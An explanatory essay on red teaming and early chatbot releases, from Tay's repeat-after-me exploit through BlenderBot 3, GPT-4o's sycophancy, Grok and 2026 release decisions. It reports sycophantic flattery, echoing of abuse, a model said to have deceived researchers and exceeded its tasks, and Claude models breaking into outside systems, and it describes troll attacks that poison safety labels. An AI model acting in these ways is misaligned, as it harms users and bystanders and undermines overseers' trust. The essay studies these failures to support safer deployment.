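The last lesson in "Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products" is that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete. According to the paper, a determined attacker with enough resources can be expected to get through eventually, so the aim is to make attacks harder through repeated rounds of testing and repair. This would be a poor excuse for Tay, though a company could use it after any failure. The repeat-after-me attack required no money or skill, so testing should have removed it early.

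### What a clean test result proves

Suppose testers collect 3,000 random replies from a chatbot and find nothing wrong. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)^3000. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.001, so the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 0.1 per cent of replies are bad. Tay posted about 96,000 tweets, so a failure rate near that limit could still have produced about 96 bad ones.

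Dividing three by the number of clean replies gives a rough upper limit on the rate of bad ones. To lower that limit to one bad tweet in 96,000, the testers would need about 288,000 clean replies. The automated method of Perez and colleagues produced more than that, but people could not easily read so many. A classifier would have to judge them instead, and any offensive reply it missed would count as clean.

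The calculation also assumes that real users will behave like the testers, and a larger sample does not make them more likely to. The same DeepMind chatbot failed on 3.7 per cent of one set of questions and more than 40 per cent of another. The problem is even clearer with Tay, because testers could have had many friendly conversations without typing "repeat after me", while users who knew the command could make Tay fail almost whenever they wanted. Testers therefore need to search separately for inputs that reliably cause failures, although even that search cannot prove that no others exist.

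### Is red teaming "security theater"?

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed 104 research papers and six red-teaming exercises, including those on Bing Chat and Gopher. They found no agreement on what red teaming is, who should do it or what developers should report afterwards. Some testers with little time kept returning to the harms that were easiest to produce. All six exercises found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. They conclude that offering red teaming as the answer to every safety concern "verges on security theater", meaning that it reassures people more than it protects them.

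The reviewers found no case in which a release was stopped, but they relied on public reports, and a company that quietly abandons a model has little reason to publish one. Developers may also have fixed the problems testers found, but Feffer and colleagues often could not tell because the companies disclosed so little. Lee's assurance that Microsoft had "stress-tested" Tay is hard to assess for the same reason.

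Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge the scepticism about red teaming but reply that it was never meant to produce a safety score or a guarantee. Standard tests measure known harms, while red teams can find new ones and check how a particular product might fail. The critics partly agree, because in all six of their cases red teaming exposed harmful behaviour that other methods seemed to have missed.

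Even when red teaming finds serious problems, the findings may not stop a launch. Microsoft's red team identifies risks, and the product teams are responsible for fixing them. In 2023 Microsoft said it had committed to independent red teaming of all high-risk AI systems before deployment, but it did not say which findings would stop a launch. Feffer and colleagues suggest that organisations decide how much risk is acceptable before testing starts. For Tay, Microsoft could have decided in advance not to launch if any tester got the bot to post Holocaust denial. Under that rule, the launch would have been delayed if a single tester had done so by typing "repeat after me".

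## Does Tay count against releasing early and learning from users?

Tay is strong evidence against one way of releasing early, in which an untried bot answers anyone who writes to it and posts its answers in public. It is much weaker evidence against private trials, or against learning from users' conversations after someone has filtered them. However well a company tests a system, its users will find faults that its testers missed. Some people conclude that developers should release early, because only real use will reveal those faults, while others conclude that they should hold back, because strangers will suffer from them.

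### The case for learning in public

In his apology for Tay, Peter Lee also defended experimenting in public. He wrote that developers have to iterate with many people, "often in public forums", because nobody can foresee every misuse. He added that they should enter each forum with great caution and improve without offending people, a standard Tay had failed within hours.

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, makes a fuller case for iterative deployment, which means releasing successive versions to the public and learning from each how to improve the next. The company says it once expected AI to jump suddenly from toy problems to changing the world. It therefore treated weak systems as practice for a dangerous one, and at first withheld its language model GPT-2 for fear of malicious use. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems,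 so the problems of one should help developers prepare for the next. Gradual releases also give society time to adapt.

This argument works only if early failures resemble later ones and do little damage. OpenAI accepts that a model's risks might one day outweigh its benefits, and says it might then limit the model to trusted users or release tools the model had developed instead of the model itself.

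OpenAI's experience offers some evidence for learning from users. It began giving outside developers and researchers access to its language models in June 2020, and about two years later it reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work unattended for long periods, which failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored access. The users were OpenAI's own staff, so this case is stronger evidence for learning from real use than for learning from the public.

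### The case for caution

Dinan and colleagues ask who is harmed by a release and who benefits from it. Microsoft stood to gain research data and a popular product from Tay. The people who chatted with Tay had at least chosen to do so, but Zoe Quinn, whom Tay insulted in front of its followers, had not agreed to take part in any test.

Whether such a trade is acceptable depends partly on one's ethics. Dinan and colleagues imagine a companion chatbot that comforts millions of people and harms a handful. Someone who adds up benefits and harms may approve of it, while someone who puts individual rights first may not. Dinan and colleagues also cite surveys in which white men rated the same behaviour as less risky than other people did. A development team that consults only itself may therefore underestimate how risky a release seems to the people it is most likely to hurt.

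Some harms are also permanent. Microsoft could delete Tay's tweets but not the screenshots, and whatever the company learned would help later users but not Quinn. This objection is stronger for systems that can do worse things than insult people. It doesn't justify withholding every system, because people also lose out when a useful one isn't released. Dinan and colleagues also warn against deciding on imagined harms alone.

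Their framework for deciding on a release has eight parts. Developers should work out:

- what the system is for
- who will use it, including people it is not meant for
- what good and harm it might do
- what tests show about those effects
- what outside experts and affected communities think
- which policies could limit the harm
- what to tell users
- how users can report problems, and how those reports will lead to changes

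Dinan and colleagues offer this as guidance and do not want it to block useful research except in extreme circumstances. The item on audience is the most revealing in Tay's case, because Microsoft had defined its intended audience closely but seems to have thought much less about unintended users, such as those on 4chan's politics board.

### Staged release

Staged release is a compromise between the two positions. The developer gives a small group access first and widens access as evidence of safety grows. For a chatbot demonstration, Dinan and colleagues suggest a trial with people who resemble the intended audience, followed by a small release with a password, a minimum age and a cap on the number of users. The developer can cut off abusive users, or everyone if a new danger appears. If a model exists in several versions, the developer can leave the version likely to have the greatest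 impact until last.

A small first stage can easily miss a rare kind of user. If one person in 1,000 would try to make a bot repeat abuse, a trial with 100 randomly chosen people probably won't include any of them. Invited users are also likely to behave better than the public, so developers need to recruit some hostile testers for the early stages.

### Four separate decisions

A developer can make four decisions about an early release separately: how many people can use the system, whether it posts in public, how it learns from users, and how fast staff can withdraw it. Arguments about "releasing early" often treat these as one decision. A chatbot can talk privately with a million people, and limiting a bot to ten users doesn't limit its audience if it posts publicly on Twitter. If a system learns online, one user's abuse can show up in another's conversation within minutes. Retraining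 in batches gives staff time to remove the abuse first.

Microsoft let anyone on Twitter write to Tay and let Tay reply in public. The public replies were especially damaging because they gave attackers an audience, showed other users which tricks worked, and carried insults to people who had never contacted the bot. Microsoft made this worse by withdrawing Tay slowly, since each hour added thousands of unchecked posts. It is still unknown whether online learning added to the damage.

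### BlenderBot 3: private chat and batch retraining

Meta made nearly the opposite choices with BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot released in August 2022. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) cite Tay as an example of a bot that met adversarial users. People talked to BlenderBot 3 one to one, on a website meant for adults in the United States. According to Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), users had to acknowledge that the bot might make offensive statements and agree not to provoke such statements. Trolls could still accept those terms, but users at least knew that they were taking part in research.

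A safety classifier and a list of keywords checked both the user's message and the bot's reply before the reply appeared. If either looked unsafe, the bot changed the subject. Tay seems to have had no such effective check on text that users told it to repeat. Shuster and colleagues also say they would retrain the model in large batches and never update it online.

Users still got offensive replies. Within days, Fortune (2022) reported that the bot had repeated antisemitic stereotypes and false claims about a stolen election. Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, called such replies "painful" but defended the public demonstration as necessary for building robust systems. She reported that users had flagged 0.11 per cent of 260,000 messages, or about 290, as inappropriate.

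That figure probably understated the problem. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. Users flagged about 0.1 per cent of the bot's messages as inappropriate, but paid reviewers judged 1.1 per cent of a sample inappropriate. At that rate, a bot that posted as much as Tay would have published about 1,000 inappropriate tweets in 16 hours. A failure rate that a company might accept in private conversations with consenting adults could therefore be disastrous on Twitter.

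Xu and colleagues counted a conversation as adversarial if the safety classifier flagged more than 5 per cent of its messages. By that rough measure, about a quarter of the conversations were adversarial. The bot's replies were inappropriate 2.4 per cent of the time in adversarial conversations and 0.6 per cent of the time in the others.

The researchers then tried several ways of learning from the conversations, using a smaller version of the model. When they simply added all the users' messages to its training data, the share of its replies that an automatic evaluator rated as good fell from 83.3 to 79.0 per cent. They did better when they trained a separate model to tell good replies from bad and used its ratings to encourage the good replies and discourage the bad. This raised the share to 90.4 per cent, and a second round raised it to 94.5.

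Better replies were not automatically safer. In the most hostile conversations, the version that scored 90.4 per cent for quality gave safe replies 59.8 per cent of the time, compared with 64.2 per cent for the original small model. The share of safe replies rose to 99.6 per cent when the researchers trained the model to change the subject only in unsafe conversations.

The strongest support for learning from users comes from the safety classifier. Researchers had trained the original on standard collections of abusive messages, many written by paid workers, and it scored between 80 and 94 out of 100 on tests of the same kind. It scored 51 on real conversations from the website, and 98 after retraining on examples from those conversations. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the original, which had already screened these conversations, so any unsafe replies left in them were ones it had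 missed. Even so, the paid workers had evidently not anticipated much of what the public would do.

Learning from users is harder when trolls also rate the messages. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, trained a filter for unsafe messages on examples labelled safe or unsafe by simulated users. With honest users, its error rate was 4 per cent. When half the users were trolls who reversed most of their labels, the rate rose to 31 per cent. The best defence compared each user's labels with the predictions of a model trained on other examples. It discarded everything from users who disagreed with the model too often, and suspicious labels from the rest, which cut the error rate to 12 per cent.

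The same defence raised the error rate from 21 to 28 per cent against "gaslight trolls", who sent only subtly unsafe messages and always marked them safe. This was perhaps because the data contained no correctly labelled messages of that kind. A coordinated group like the one on 4chan could use this tactic, so batch retraining still needs people to check what goes into each batch.

### The GPT-4o update: a failure without trolls

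In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Automated evaluations of the update generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with other users', and those who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' impression against the favourable numbers. It launched the update and later admitted that this was "the wrong call".

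An A/B test is a form of staged release, and OpenAI was misled by the results of this one. People tend to like flattery, so a test of what they liked was bound to favour a flattering model. Users' ratings had probably also helped to make the model sycophantic. The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. Filtering out trolls would not have helped, because sincere users can prefer agreeable answers.

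OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on Friday 25 April and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Anyone on Twitter could see Tay failing, but each ChatGPT user saw only their own conversations. This privacy protects bystanders but makes some failures harder to notice.

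Afterwards, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to block a launch based on testers' impressions, even when the metrics are good. It also planned to try some updates first with volunteers who want to give feedback.

### Grok: the closest parallel to Tay

In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X (formerly Twitter), posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that an update on the night of 7 July had accidentally restored some deprecated instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, the instructions led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts on X, even extremist ones.

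Grok and Tay both answered strangers in public on the same network, each for about 16 hours before its company stepped in. If xAI's explanation is right, a written instruction made Grok echo its users, much as the repeat-after-me command did with Tay. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which would describe Tay equally well.

As with Tay, the cause is open to dispute. xAI blamed the instructions and said the underlying language model was not at fault. But in a post reproduced by Maginative, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's behaviour through its instructions, and complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". That suggests bad source material also contributed. PolitiFact reports that on the evening of 8 July, Grok's own posts gave another cause, "an earlier model iteration". This doesn't match xAI's account and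 shows why a chatbot's explanation of its own failure is poor evidence.

The comparison with Grok fails on two points. xAI's explanation does not involve Grok learning from its users, so the case is not evidence about online learning. Grok was also an established product, but its earlier public use did not protect it because the fault came from an update that changed how it behaved. A developer therefore needs to repeat its safety tests for each update to a bot that posts in public. xAI could have run the new version privately on a few hundred hostile posts from X and read the replies before letting it post.

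### Release decisions in 2026

Feffer and colleagues found no case in which red teaming led a company not to release a model, but internal tests have since stopped at least one release. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October and which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Gangwar (2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

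OpenAI has also said it will advocate for international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". Although it is committed to iterative deployment, it thus accepts that some test results should prevent a release, even though it then can't learn about that model from the public.

The US government now has a part in decisions about how models are released. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so the company did not design that staged release alone.

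Delaying a release does not always protect the public, because a system can cause harm while its developer is still working on it. Tay's accidental return during repairs was a mild example. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests, after a configuration error gave the models internet access. Like Quinn, the owners of those systems had not agreed to take part in a test. Developers therefore need to contain a system before testing it, as well as before releasing it.
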